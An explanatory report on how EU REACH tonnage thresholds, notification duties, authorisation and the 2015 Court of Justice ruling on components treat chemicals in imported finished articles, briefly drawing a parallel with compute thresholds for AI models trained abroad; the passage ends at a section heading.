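# Imported Goods and Quantity Thresholds: How Chemicals in Finished Articles Escape Registration, and the Parallel with AI Models Trained Abroad

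## Quantity thresholds, importers and finished articles

Chemical laws often use volume triggers, which are legal duties that begin only when a firm makes, imports or uses more than a stated quantity of a substance. One of the most important is in REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), the European Union's main chemicals law. Its formal title is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the system. A company must file data on a substance before making or importing one tonne or more of it in a year. But if the substance enters the EU inside a finished product, such as a bicycle grip, the importer usually has to file much less, or nothing. Some AI laws now use a comparable trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model, and models trained abroad raise a comparable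 difficulty.

### Why regulators count tonnes

The recitals of REACH, the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that open an EU law, give two reasons for a quantity trigger. The first is the cost to makers and importers, who have to assess the hazards of what they sell only above a certain volume, so that they can "carry the associated burden". The second is that the more of a substance firms make or import, the more of it is likely to reach people and the environment, so the data requirements rise with volume. The trigger also keeps laboratories outside registration without a separate exemption, because scientific research normally uses less than a tonne a year.

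Tonnage is a crude proxy for risk because it does not measure toxicity, and a few hundred kilograms of a potent carcinogen can matter more than a shipload of salt. Its advantage is that a firm knows how much of a substance it has bought or made before anyone has tested it. This argument does not appear in the recitals, but it is hard to see how a system for collecting missing hazard data could start from the hazards.

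Of the two official reasons, the exposure argument still holds for finished goods, because a tonne of softening agent in handlebar grips may reach as many people as a tonne in any other form. The burden argument is weaker, because a bicycle importer may have no chemist and may not know what the grips contain.

### The one-tonne rule

Article 5 of REACH is headed "No data, no market". Article 6 requires any manufacturer or importer of a substance, on its own or in a mixture, to register it with ECHA once the firm's quantity reaches one tonne a year. The firm must file a dossier and pay a fee before the manufacture or import goes ahead. The dossier identifies the firm and the substance, describes the substance's uses, gives its classification and safe-use guidance, and summarises the studies of its properties. Higher tonnages require more studies.

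| Quantity per firm per year | What the firm must supply |
|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | No registration |
| 1 to 10 tonnes | The basic data set in Annex VII (for some older substances, only its physical and chemical part) |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | Annexes VII and VIII, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | The above, and proposals for the tests in Annex IX |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | The above, and proposals for the tests in Annex X |

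The chemical safety report, required from ten tonnes, assesses the substance's dangers to health and the environment and its physical hazards, such as flammability. If the substance belongs to one of the listed hazard classes, or is persistent, toxic and prone to build up in living things, the registrant must also estimate exposure and describe the risk for each identified use. ECHA then normally has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. This check does not cover the quality of the data. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the registrant may start.

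The scheme applies the same one-tonne threshold, and the same steps above it, to importers and domestic manufacturers. reachonline.eu's *Article 3* reproduces the current definitions. An importer is any person or company based in the EU that is responsible for physically bringing goods into its customs territory, and a manufacturer is one based in the EU that makes the substance there. The foreign producer has no registration duty, since a European authority can more easily hold a European company to account. But it may appoint an "only representative" in the EU to take over the importers' duties, and its customers then count only as users of the substance. ECHA advises companies considering importing an unregistered substance to ask their supplier about this option first.

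Companies register the ingredients of a mixture rather than the mixture itself, and an importer must add up the amount of each ingredient across everything it brings in. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains this rule in its *Guidance for new registrants under UK REACH*, which covers the version of the law that Great Britain kept after leaving the EU. Suppose a company imports 15 tonnes of a cleaning fluid that is 4% solvent and 10 tonnes of a polish that is 5% the same solvent. The products contain 0.6 and 0.5 tonnes of solvent, each below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 tonnes, so the company must register the solvent.

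Tonnage is counted separately for each company, so ten unconnected importers bringing in 0.9 tonnes each would add nine tonnes to the European market without registering any of it. The rule therefore misses some chemicals even when they are imported in labelled drums, in addition to those it misses in finished products.

### Where equal treatment ends

Under REACH, a substance is a natural or manufactured chemical element or compound, together with any additive needed to keep it stable and any impurity left over from the production process. Table salt is a substance. A mixture, such as wall paint, combines two or more substances. An article is an object whose function depends more on its shape, surface or design than on its chemical composition. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) gives the example of a one-piece plastic spoon. A spoon works because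 of its shape, and a steel or wooden one would do the same job. Most manufactured goods, such as sofas, clocks and bicycles, consist of several articles joined together, and ECHA calls these goods complex objects.

The same material can pass through all three categories on its way to the shop. HSENI, the health and safety regulator in Northern Ireland, illustrates the change with aluminium. Miners extract bauxite, refiners turn it into aluminium oxide, which is a substance, and further processing follows. At some point a manufacturer gives the material a shape, surface or design that determines its main function, and it becomes an article. Under the recitals, a solid mixture likewise stays a mixture until someone gives it the specific shape that makes it an article. In practice this point can be hard to identify, and much official guidance exists to help firms do so.

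The duty to register a chemical depends on the form in which it is imported. Suppose a company brings five tonnes a year of a plasticiser, an additive that softens plastic, into the EU for use in bicycle grips. If the plasticiser arrives in drums, the company is importing a substance and must register it. If a foreign supplier has already blended it into plastic granules, the company is importing a mixture but must still register the five tonnes of plasticiser in it. If the supplier moulds the granules into grips before shipping them, the company is importing articles and no longer has to register the plasticiser, even though the quantity is the same. Article 7, which governs articles, requires registration only where the maker intends the object to release the substance, as with a scented toy, or where ECHA suspects a dangerous release and orders registration. DGUV's *Articles*, from the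 German statutory accident insurers, likewise states that importers need not register the articles themselves, although certain duties apply to the substances inside.

Article 7 of REACH applies in the same terms to a company that moulds grips in the EU and to one that imports them. The difference arises earlier, in the supply of plasticiser. Whoever made or imported the European moulder's plasticiser in quantity had to register it, and probably passed on the cost in the price, while the foreign moulder's plasticiser never went through that registration.

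How much information this loses depends on who else handles the chemical. If other firms have already registered the plasticiser, ECHA has the hazard data and mainly lacks a record of the tonnage arriving in grips. If no firm in the EU makes or imports it except in finished goods, ECHA may have no dossier on it.

### The Candidate List and four legal instruments

REACH does not rely on tonnage alone. A substance of very high concern (SVHC) is one that authorities have formally identified as, for example, carcinogenic, toxic for reproduction or very persistent. ECHA publishes these substances on its Candidate List, which reached 253 entries on 4 February 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Some entries cover whole groups, so the number of chemicals is higher. A listing triggers duties for articles that contain the substance,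 including notification. Registration requires a full dossier for harmless and hazardous substances alike, whereas notification is a much shorter filing about an SVHC in an article. In it, the article's importer or producer identifies itself and the substance, and gives the substance's classification, its function in the article and a rough tonnage range. Authorisation is a system of permits. As Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* (2026) notes, a listed substance may later move to a separate Authorisation List, and companies then cannot use it without applying for permission. The European Commission grants permission if the applicant shows adequate control of the risks or, failing that, if the benefits to society outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. The permit concerns use within the EU, which limits its effect on goods made elsewhere. A restriction is any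 ban or condition on making a substance, using it or placing it on the market. Placing on the market means supplying something to someone else, paid or free, and under REACH it includes importing, so a restriction can cover both domestic and imported articles.

This structure will stay in place for now. The Commission had planned a full revision of REACH since 2020, but on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that it would not propose one, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission intends to amend the technical annexes instead, which could raise the data requirements for low tonnages but leaves the body of the law unchanged, including the boundary between a mixture and an article.

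### Two kinds of leakage

Economists call it leakage when a rule in one place pushes the regulated activity somewhere else. Here the term also covers a regulated thing that enters the jurisdiction in a form the rule does not count. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The bicycle grip belongs to the first kind. The plasticiser is physically in the EU, in roughly the amount that would have triggered registration if it had come in a drum, but the rule does not count it when it arrives in a finished article. A laboratory could cut up a grip and measure its contents, and a legislator could, at least in principle, close the gap with a rule that counts them.

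In the second kind, the regulated activity moves abroad and only its product comes back. REACH's rules on intermediates, which are chemicals made only to be turned into something else, provide an example. A European plant that makes substance A, isolates it, and converts it on the same site into substance B must register A if it makes a tonne or more a year, although the dossier is lighter when A stays under strict containment. If the plant moves to another continent and ships B to Europe, the importer registers B, but nobody registers A because it never enters the EU. Unlike the grip, which still contains its plasticiser, a drum of pure B contains no A to count, and any exposure to A now falls on workers outside the EU.

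A single product can involve both. The grips carry plasticiser into Europe, and the moulding, with any solvents and fumes it involved, was done in another country.

A volume threshold can apply to an input that was turned into something else abroad, before import. Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are themselves exempt from registration. But a company that imports a polymer must register the monomers, the small molecules linked together to make it, if nobody further up the supply chain has done so, if they account for at least 2% of the polymer's weight, and if they total a tonne or more a year. This is workable because the monomer's units remain in the chain, so a chemist can work out from the polymer roughly how much was used, whereas intermediate A may leave no such record once it has become B.

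### The corresponding terms for AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a volume trigger that imposes legal duties when training passes a stated number of FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research organisation GovAI, defends the measure on grounds that would be familiar to a chemicals regulator. Compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and regulators can quantify it, measure it early and have outsiders verify it. The paper also describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, suitable for deciding which models need a closer look but not, on its own, what their developers must do. Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone with suitable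 hardware can copy and run anywhere.

Neither the chemical nor the AI literature seems to compare the two kinds of threshold on this point, so the parallel is an inference from the two sets of rules. A model can be trained entirely in one country and its finished weights imported into another. This raises the question of how far a duty that depends on the amount of computation still applies when all of that computation took place outside the law's jurisdiction. A second question is whether the imported file resembles the grip, the polymer or substance B.

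## How REACH counts a substance inside an imported article

A company that imports five tonnes of plasticiser inside moulded bicycle grips does not have to register it under the ordinary rules, but Article 7 of REACH may still require the company to submit a full registration or a short notification to ECHA. The requirement for each substance depends on whether the goods are intended to release it, whether it is on the Candidate List, how much of it the company imports in a year, and whether another company has already registered it for the same use.

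### Goods that release a substance on purpose

Article 7(1) requires a full registration, with a fee, when a company imports more than one tonne of a substance a year in articles designed to release it during normal or foreseeable use. Few goods meet this release condition. ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) treats a release as intended only if it is needed for a secondary function, distinct from the article's main one. Tights impregnated with skin lotion qualify, because their main function is clothing and the lotion works only if it leaves the fabric. A scented toy also qualifies. Rubber wearing off a tyre does not count as an intended release, and neither does leftover dye washing out of a shirt.

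If an object's main function is to release a substance, the ordinary rules apply instead. A pen is a container of ink, so its importer must count the ink's ingredients as if they had arrived in a drum. Article 7(1) therefore covers only articles that have another main function and release a substance as an extra, and there are few of these besides scented and lotion-treated goods.

The grip fails the test even though some of its plasticiser may escape. Manufacturers often soften PVC, a plastic, with additives called phthalates, and ECHA notes that these leave its surface continuously. The emission has no function, so it is not an intended release and would not trigger Article 7(1) in any quantity. This is odd if the reason for counting tonnes is exposure, as the recitals of REACH suggest, because a cyclist's exposure does not depend on what the manufacturer intended.

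When an article is intended to release a substance, the importer counts all of that substance in the article, including the part that is never released. In one of ECHA's examples, a company imports three articles, each containing 60 tonnes of the same substance. Article A has no intended release, article B releases 40 of its 60 tonnes, and article C releases 10. The company must register 120 tonnes, the full amount in B and C, and does not count the 60 tonnes in A.

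The threshold applies to each substance separately, however, so the ingredients of many blends fall below it. Suppose a company imports 30 tonnes of scented toys a year, and a fragrance mixture makes up to 15% of their weight. The toys then contain up to 4.5 tonnes of fragrance, and an ingredient would have to make up more than about 22% of the mixture to exceed one tonne. If the mixture had ten ingredients in equal parts, none would need registration.

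ECHA's public database does not mark registrations made under Article 7(1), so outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies have made them. In *Advancing REACH*, a report for the German Environment Agency, Führ, Schenten and colleagues (2020) think it reasonable to assume that someone has generally already registered the substance for that use, in which case Article 7(6) cancels the duty to register. They cite an earlier study in which Hermann and Bunke concluded that extending the duty from intended releases to all foreseeable ones would change little in practice while Article 7(6) remained unchanged.

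### Notifying a substance of very high concern

The duty to notify an SVHC applies whether or not the article is meant to release it. Article 7(2), reproduced in REACH Online's *Article 7*, requires notification if the substance makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight and the company imports more than one tonne of it a year in such articles. Two exemptions can cancel the duty.

If a bicycle has two 100-gram grips that contain an SVHC at 2% by weight, it carries 4 grams of the substance. A company that imports 50,000 of these bicycles a year brings in 200 kilograms and does not have to notify. At 300,000 bicycles, it brings in 1.2 tonnes and must notify unless an exemption applies. The one-tonne threshold corresponds to 250,000 bicycles. As with ordinary registration, imports are counted separately for each company, so if six unrelated companies each imported 50,000 bicycles, none would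 have to notify.

Each importer has to add up the amount of the substance in all its products. If the company with 50,000 bicycles also sold garden hoses containing 900 kilograms of the same plasticiser, its total would be 1.1 tonnes, and one notification would cover both products. The total excludes articles that contain 0.1% or less of the substance, however many the company imports.

ECHA's own bicycle example shows how much a smaller importer can bring in without notifying. The company imports 10,000 bicycles a year. The inner tubes are 20% SVHC by weight and contain 0.4 tonnes of it in total. The tyres contain 0.5 tonnes of a different SVHC, at 4.7% by weight, and the grips contain 5 kilograms of a third. All three substances exceed 0.1% of the articles they are in, but the importer notifies none of them because each total is below a tonne. Even if the tubes and tyres had contained the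 same substance, the total would have been about 0.9 tonnes, still below the threshold. The importer does have to inform its customers, under a separate duty that has no tonnage threshold.

Under Article 7(7), a company has six months to notify ECHA from the day the agency adds a substance to the Candidate List, and it need not notify for goods it imported before the listing. Each update of the list can therefore create new duties for products that have not changed.

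### What ECHA learns from each filing

Both filings start at one tonne, but they contain very different amounts of information.

| | Registration of a substance in articles | Notification of an SVHC in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard information | Summaries of studies, with more required at higher tonnages | The official classification, which the firm can copy from the Candidate List documents |
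| Use and exposure | Uses of the substance; above 10 tonnes a chemical safety report, which for hazardous substances covers exposure during the article's use and disposal | A brief description of what the substance does in the article and what the article is for |
| Quantity | The tonnage, which also sets the data requirements | A range, such as 1 to 10 tonnes |
| Later changes | The firm must update the dossier | Updating is voluntary |
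| Quality checks | ECHA can check whether the dossier complies | Only national authorities enforce the duty |

The importer of 300,000 bicycles would tell ECHA little more than that the SVHC softens bicycle grips and that the quantity is between 1 and 10 tonnes. It would not have to do any testing beyond that needed to establish the concentration.

One argument for so short a form is that authorities identify an SVHC only after examining evidence of its hazards, so they mainly need to know where it ends up. According to ECHA, they can use the notifications to decide whether a substance needs an authorisation requirement or a restriction. The agency also publishes the non-confidential parts. Notifications are much less useful for this purpose if they go out of date. A company that notified 2 tonnes and now imports 200 has no legal duty to correct the record, although ECHA strongly encourages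 it.

The short form also does not cover substances outside the Candidate List, such as a new plasticiser that enters the EU only in finished goods and that nobody has tested well enough for the authorities to list it. Registration data would be most useful for substances like this.

### The exemption for excluded exposure

Under Article 7(3), an importer does not have to submit a notification if it can rule out exposure of people and the environment during normal or foreseeable use, including disposal. The importer must then give the recipient of the article suitable instructions.

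ECHA reads this strictly. The company has to show that the substance does not reach people or the environment at any stage of the article's life, including after disposal. It could point to a sealed casing that is unlikely to break even in the waste stream, or to leaching tests showing that the substance stays in the material. A soft PVC grip that emits phthalates from its surface could hardly pass. ECHA adds that proving that no exposure occurs may take more work than filing the notification.

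The test is weak because importers decide for themselves whether they qualify. ECHA recommends only that they keep a written justification for inspectors. Führ and colleagues point out that REACH gives no criteria for the assessment and no specific mechanism for verifying it. A national inspector who doubts a company's reasoning has to argue about migration rates and waste treatment without a legal standard.

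### The exemption for uses already registered

Article 7(6) is a broader exemption. It removes the duties under Article 7(1) and 7(2), and ECHA's power under Article 7(5), whenever anyone has already registered the substance "for that use", even a company with no connection to the importer. If a German chemical company has registered the plasticiser for use in bicycle grips, a Dutch bicycle importer need not notify, even if its grips come from a factory that has never bought anything from the German company.

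The reasoning is that ECHA should not collect the same information twice. This holds for hazard data but not for quantities, because the German company's dossier covers only the tonnes it makes or imports itself. ECHA would not learn that another 1.2 tonnes a year was arriving in finished bicycles, or who was importing them.

Deciding whether two uses are the same is also difficult. ECHA tells companies to compare the function of the substance, the type of article and the process used to add the substance, though for an importer only the use of the finished article matters. Registrants describe their uses with standard codes, and a single code covers all plastic articles. ECHA warns in its guidance that the codes alone are not enough to show that two uses are the same. A registrant using the plastics code might have assessed garden furniture but not something that a person grips for hours.

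The importer may be unable to find out more. REACH normally treats the precise use of a substance as confidential, so ECHA's public database usually shows little beyond the broad category. An EU manufacturer that buys a hazardous chemical receives a safety data sheet describing its uses, but the importer of a finished article may not get one. ECHA suggests that the importer contact the registrants or a trade association. Führ and colleagues add that the dossiers are often deficient, partly because chemical manufacturers do not understand how their customers use their products.

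ECHA acknowledges that an honest importer may therefore find it easier to notify than to prove that it doesn't have to. A less careful importer can stop looking once it finds a registration that mentions plastic articles. In a review that Führ and colleagues cite, the European Commission named such overly broad descriptions as a probable reason ECHA has received so few notifications. Companies that rely on Article 7(6) do not have to tell ECHA, so no one knows how many rely on it or how many are right to.

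Führ and colleagues propose writing the comparison into law. An importer would have to match the substance's identity, function, concentration, manner of incorporation, conditions of exposure and type of article, and notify ECHA that it was using the exemption. Registrants would have to supply matching detail, including the concentration in the article. Importers can currently use the exemption without telling ECHA, so the notification alone would show the agency where the substance was. It would also remove much of the exemption's appeal, since a company would have to file something either way.

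### The power to demand a registration

The drafters of REACH foresaw that some harmful substances would escape both duties. Article 7(5) therefore allows ECHA to order a full registration for any substance in articles, SVHC or not, if a company imports more than one tonne of it a year and ECHA has grounds for suspecting that the articles release it and that the release poses a risk to health or the environment. The release need not be intentional. In principle, ECHA could use this power to require registration of the untested plasticiser in the grips.

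ECHA had not used the power by June 2020, when Führ and colleagues completed their report. The standard of evidence does not seem to be the obstacle, since the law requires suspicion rather than proof. Führ and colleagues argue, by analogy with the EU Court's case law on precaution, that only a purely hypothetical suspicion would be too weak. But neither REACH nor ECHA's guidance defines sufficient grounds. REACH also sets no procedure for these decisions. Article 7(8) provides a committee procedure for implementing measures, but it belongs to the Commission. Führ and colleagues think ECHA has probably held back because a company that received an order could challenge it in the European courts. ECHA would then be defending the first decision of its kind, under an undefined standard and without a set procedure.

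ECHA can act only against a company that imports more than a tonne of the substance, and for substances outside the Candidate List it receives no notifications that would identify those companies. Article 7(6) applies here too, so ECHA cannot order a registration if anyone else has already registered the substance for the same use.

Führ and colleagues suggest two remedies. The Commission could adopt criteria for grounds for suspicion, which would need only an implementing act and would put no new duty on industry. A bolder change would reverse the burden of proof, so that ECHA could demand a registration for any substance above one tonne in articles unless the importer showed that exposure was impossible. That would mean amending the body of REACH, which the Commission decided in 2026 not to reopen.

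### 0.1% of what?

In the bicycle example above, the SVHC makes up 2% of the grip's weight, but the same 4 grams are only about 0.03% of a 12-kilogram bicycle. If the whole bicycle is treated as the article, the importer never has to notify, even if it brings in a million bicycles containing four tonnes of the substance in total. The grips would have to be 6% SVHC for the bicycle to reach 0.1%. The same grips shipped separately as spare parts would meet the concentration test.

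REACH does not specify which weight to use when an object consists of several articles. In February 2011 the Commission sent member states a note that favoured using the weight of the whole product, and in April ECHA published guidance that did the same. That edition gave the example of a laptop with different concentrations of an SVHC in its chassis and its transformer, where only the concentration in the entire laptop mattered. In a covering note, ECHA's executive director acknowledged that some member states disagreed. INERIS's *Avis de la cour européenne de justice* (2015), a notice from the French helpdesk on chemicals law, lists them as France, Germany, Belgium, Sweden and Denmark, along with Norway, which applies REACH without being an EU member.

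In June 2011 the French government told companies that in France the 0.1% threshold would apply to each component. Two trade federations, one for retailers and one for DIY stores, challenged this notice before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Conseil d'État asked the EU Court of Justice for an interpretation (case C-106/14). The Court's advocates general advise it before it rules, and Kokott (2015) did so in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015*. Several governments had given the example of a bicycle with plasticisers in its handlebars, and she used it throughout.

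Much of the argument was about the wording of REACH. Nothing in its definition of an article ends that status when someone attaches the article to another one. Under REACH, an article stops being an article only when it becomes waste. A handlebar keeps its shape when it is fitted to a bicycle, and arguably it performs its function only there. Kokott allowed an exception, which she expected to be rare, for a part that loses its own shape, surface and design during assembly. A tyre is probably the kind of case she had in mind. In ECHA's later guidance, the rubber of the casing, the tread and the edges starts out with different concentrations of an SVHC, but curing fuses it into one body, so the importer calculates a single percentage for the whole tyre.

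The Commission answered that lawmakers would have mentioned components if they had wanted to include them. Some restrictions in REACH apply to articles "or any parts" of them, and lawmakers had considered similar wording for Article 7 without adopting it. Kokott conceded that lawmakers could have been clearer. But one of those restrictions, on cadmium, came from an older directive that did not use the term "article" and so had to mention parts. Lawmakers might also have dropped the wording from Article 7 because they thought it superfluous, or because they could not agree. The drafting history therefore does not settle the matter.

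### The cost of looking inside

The federations' most concrete objection was the cost of testing. They told the Court that examining a shoe as a whole would cost between €2,200 and €2,400, while examining each of its components would cost €22,800. The Commission added that suppliers outside the EU often did not know what their parts contained, or treated that information as a trade secret.

Kokott, following an argument from Germany, replied that the whole-product method did not save importers this work. ECHA's own guidance told them to find the concentration in each component first and then calculate the figure for the whole. An importer who had done that already knew which components exceeded 0.1%. Counting by component could even be simpler, because the importer needs to know only whether a part is above the limit and roughly how many tonnes are involved, not a precise figure for every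 part. In her view, the whole-product method saved work only if importers ignored the guidance and relied on estimates, which the Commission had suggested at the hearing for clear cases.

This answers the objection in principle, but a company whose supplier will not reply still faces a large bill for testing. ECHA calls chemical analysis costly and sometimes ambiguous, and prefers that importers ask their suppliers. In its bicycle example, the importer lists the parts, from spokes to brake hoods, and groups them by material. It then works out which Candidate List substances are likely in each material and sends the supplier a short list of questions. In the example, the importer receives "detailed and reliable information" from abroad.

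Kokott also considered who would gain from the whole-product rule. A European company moulding bicycle grips that contain 2% SVHC would have to notify, and would pass the cost on to European bicycle makers. A foreign factory could fit identical grips to its bicycles, where the substance would make up only 0.03% of the whole product, and ship them to the EU without anyone having to notify. The rule would therefore have rewarded companies for assembling bicycles outside the EU and importing the substance in a more finished form, though notification is cheap, so the effect on any factory's location would probably have been tiny.

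### Why importers answer for every part

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 10 September 2015 that an article used as a component of a complex product still counts as an article. The main reason, according to its press release *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015), is that REACH has no special provision for complex products, so there is no ground for treating an article inside one differently from an article on its own. The Court accepted that importers may struggle to get information from foreign suppliers, but held that this does not change their duty.

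The ruling affects importers and EU producers differently. The importer of a bicycle is also the importer of its grips, tubes and tyres, and must check each of them. A company that assembles bicycles in the EU must notify only for articles it made or assembled itself, so it need not notify for grips it bought from another European company.

The difference follows from the definitions in REACH. A producer is someone who makes or assembles an article within the EU, and a bicycle factory that buys grips has not made them. An importer is responsible for whatever it brings in, including the grips on a finished bicycle. Kokott reasoned that if the bicycle's importer were not responsible for the grips, nobody in the EU would be.

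When a bicycle is made in Europe, a company other than the bicycle factory usually has to count the grips. If a European moulder made them, the moulder counts them as their producer. If a wholesaler imported them, the wholesaler counts them as their importer. If the bicycle factory ordered them directly from abroad, the factory is the importer and has to count them. The two rules are meant to make one company responsible for each component, at the point where it is made in the EU or imported into it.

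The tonnage threshold can still produce different results for European and imported goods. Suppose a European factory makes 300,000 bicycles a year with grips that contain 4 grams of the SVHC per pair, and buys half of the grips from each of two European moulders. Each moulder uses 0.6 tonnes of the SVHC in these grips and, if it makes nothing else with that substance, does not have to notify. A company importing 300,000 finished bicycles a year with the same grips would have to notify 1.2 tonnes, unless exempt. However, somebody will normally have already registered the plasticiser that the European moulders use.

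Kokott would also have kept a duty for the European assembler to notify if a substance exceeded 0.1% of the finished product as a whole. ECHA's guidance since the judgment does not include this duty. A company that only assembles articles from EU suppliers has nothing to notify, because a supplier further up the chain should already have done so. If the assembler adds a substance of its own, such as in a glue or paint, it has to consider that substance.

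### Paint and glue

ECHA corrected its guidance in December 2015 and published a full revision in June 2017. The revision applies the Court's rule to solid parts but still allows some dilution for coatings and adhesives. A layer of paint is not a separate article, so ECHA tells companies to measure an SVHC in paint against the weight of the painted object, and an SVHC in glue against the weight of everything the glue holds together. It describes these methods as practical solutions to an otherwise difficult calculation.

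In ECHA's bicycle example, the dry paint on the frame contains 4% of an SVHC, twice the concentration in the 100-gram grips. Averaged over the 7-kilogram frame, the concentration is 0.05%, which is below the threshold. The paint on each bicycle contains about 3.8 grams of the substance, almost the same as the 4 grams in the grips. A company importing 300,000 such bicycles would bring in about 1.1 tonnes of the substance in the paint, but would have no duty to notify it, however many bicycles it imported. If it imported the same paint in drums, it would have to register the substance.

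## Why permission to use a substance stops at the border, and how restrictions fill the gap

An importer that notifies ECHA of an SVHC in its bicycle grips may keep selling them. REACH also has two stronger instruments, authorisation and restriction, but only a restriction can keep a foreign factory's grips off the EU market.

### How a company gets permission

ECHA recommends some substances from the Candidate List for Annex XIV, the Authorisation List, and the Commission decides which to add. Priority normally goes to substances that are persistent and toxic, that have widely dispersed uses, or that companies use in large volumes. Most candidates wait a long time. *SVHC in imported articles* (Schenten and Führ, 2016) reports that by July 2016 the authorities had identified 169 SVHCs and moved 31 of them to Annex XIV.

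Each entry in Annex XIV has a sunset date, after which nobody may use the substance without permission, and an application deadline at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies by the deadline can continue using the substance until the Commission decides, even if the sunset date passes first.

The application covers a particular use, such as plating a certain kind of part. The company describes how workers and the environment are exposed, examines whether a safer substance or process could replace the current one, and usually compares the costs and benefits to society. For a carcinogen with no known safe level, the company cannot rely on adequate control of the risk and must argue from the benefits and the lack of an alternative. Two ECHA committees, the Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC), give opinions, and the Commission decides.

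Permission to use a substance is temporary. On 4 February 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) granted part of an application from the Italian company Egal S.r.l. to use chromium trioxide, and set an end date for the review period. A company that wants to continue using a substance after such a date has to submit a review report justifying the use again.

Authorisation has no tonnage threshold, so a workshop that uses ten kilograms of a listed substance a year needs permission just as a large chemical plant does. Imported goods escape the requirement because the substance is used abroad, not because companies stay below a set quantity.

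### What Article 56 leaves out

Article 56 of REACH forbids manufacturers, importers and downstream users from using an Annex XIV substance, or placing it on the market for a use, without permission. A downstream user is a company that uses a chemical in its work, such as a moulder of bicycle grips. The prohibition covers activities within the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

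Article 56 does not apply when a moulder outside the EEA mixes a listed plasticiser into its plastic. By the time the grips arrive in Rotterdam, that use is over. The importer is bringing in an article, and Article 56 does not require permission for a substance already in one.

Schenten and Führ point out that the same is true of parts. A bicycle factory in Europe can buy foreign grips containing the plasticiser and fit them to its bicycles without permission, because fitting a grip is not a use of the plasticiser. The factory can therefore keep the substance in its product just by changing its supplier, without moving abroad, and the European moulder loses out.

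Eurostat's figures for 2015 give a rough idea of how much trade this could affect. That year, companies in the EU produced and sold goods worth more than €3 trillion on the EU market, and imports came to more than €1.7 trillion. A large share of the imports were articles. The figures do not show how many contained an Annex XIV substance, so they do not measure how much trade is actually affected.

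Lawmakers left imported articles out of the permit requirement on purpose. Schenten and Führ write that the provisions on articles were highly controversial until REACH was adopted in 2006, partly because of a dispute over whether obligations on imported articles would break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Lawmakers probably also had a practical reason, since a permit for a use depends on conditions in a specific workplace, such as ventilation and waste water treatment, and a European inspector has no right to enter a factory on another continent.

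The EU does not license foreign workplaces because they are difficult to inspect, but it could regulate exposure from the imported goods without inspecting any foreign factory. If a foreign moulder uses the plasticiser, its workers are exposed in the factory, but the grip itself still exposes European cyclists and whoever handles the waste.

### Whether chromium platers moved abroad

Chromium plating is a good test of whether firms relocate. Platers usually dip a metal part into a bath of chromium trioxide and pass an electric current through the bath, leaving a hard, shiny layer of chromium on the part. Chromium trioxide is a compound of chromium(VI), or hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal that causes cancer. Since its sunset date of 21 September 2017, European platers have needed permission to use it, while platers in Turkey or China have not.

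The incentive is greater for small firms because much of the cost of an application does not depend on output. Suppose an application costs €200,000 in fees, consultants and staff time, and secures seven years of use. A firm that plates 100,000 parts a year would pay about €0.29 a part, while one that plates 5,000 would pay about €5.71 and might lose its customers to a foreign competitor. The firm also risks a refusal, or a review period too short to justify a new plating line.

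There is little evidence on how many firms have moved. According to a summary of a December 2025 Commission document by Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, chromium(VI) compounds generated an unexpectedly high number of applications. Many platers evidently preferred to stay and apply, but the number of applications does not show how many firms closed or left before applying.

The European space industry's association, Eurospace (2026), reports that use of chromium(VI) has already fallen significantly under authorisation. European use would have fallen by the same amount whether companies switched to safer coatings, as authorisation intended, or ordered plated parts from abroad, and the association does not separate the two. It also warns that very strict limits could make components harder to obtain and weaken the security of supply, but this is a forecast by an interested party about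 a future rule. It adds that SEAC has acknowledged that nobody has fully assessed the effects on suppliers and customers.

A better test would compare imports of chromium-plated parts with imports of similar unplated parts before and after September 2017. If imports of the plated parts had grown faster, authorisation would be a plausible cause, although researchers would also need to check energy prices and wages. Without that comparison, there are good reasons to expect relocation but little measurement of it. Firms also have reasons to stay, such as the cost of shipping heavy parts out to be plated and back, and the need in aerospace to have a new supplier's coating approved.

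Plated parts also differ from the bicycle grip in that a properly plated tap contains none of the carcinogen. The current turns the chromium(VI) in the bath into metallic chromium, so the danger is in the plating shop rather than in the finished tap. If the plating moves abroad, the tap's importer brings no chromium(VI) into Europe, and a rule that counted or limited chromium(VI) in imported goods would not apply to the tap. Such a rule could work for some other treatments that leave chromium(VI) in the surface, including certain protective coatings on aluminium.

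### The proposal to extend authorisation to imports

The most direct fix would be to amend Article 56 to also require permission for importing an Annex XIV substance in an article, perhaps above a certain concentration. The importer of the grips would then face the same choice as the European moulder. It could apply for permission, find a supplier that used a different substance, or stop selling the grips.

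The German Environment Agency commissioned a legal study of this idea, *Enhancement of the REACH requirements for (imported) articles* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2015). Schenten and Führ summarised the argument and answered the first reactions to it in an article the following year. Both works concern whether the EU would be allowed to extend authorisation. The study did not cover whether this would be the best policy.

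The relevant treaty is the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers mandatory product rules. Schenten and Führ treat the ban and the possibility of a permit together as one such rule. Under the agreement's two main tests, a country must not treat imported products less favourably than like products made at home or in another foreign country, and its rules must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective.

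#### Like products and equal treatment

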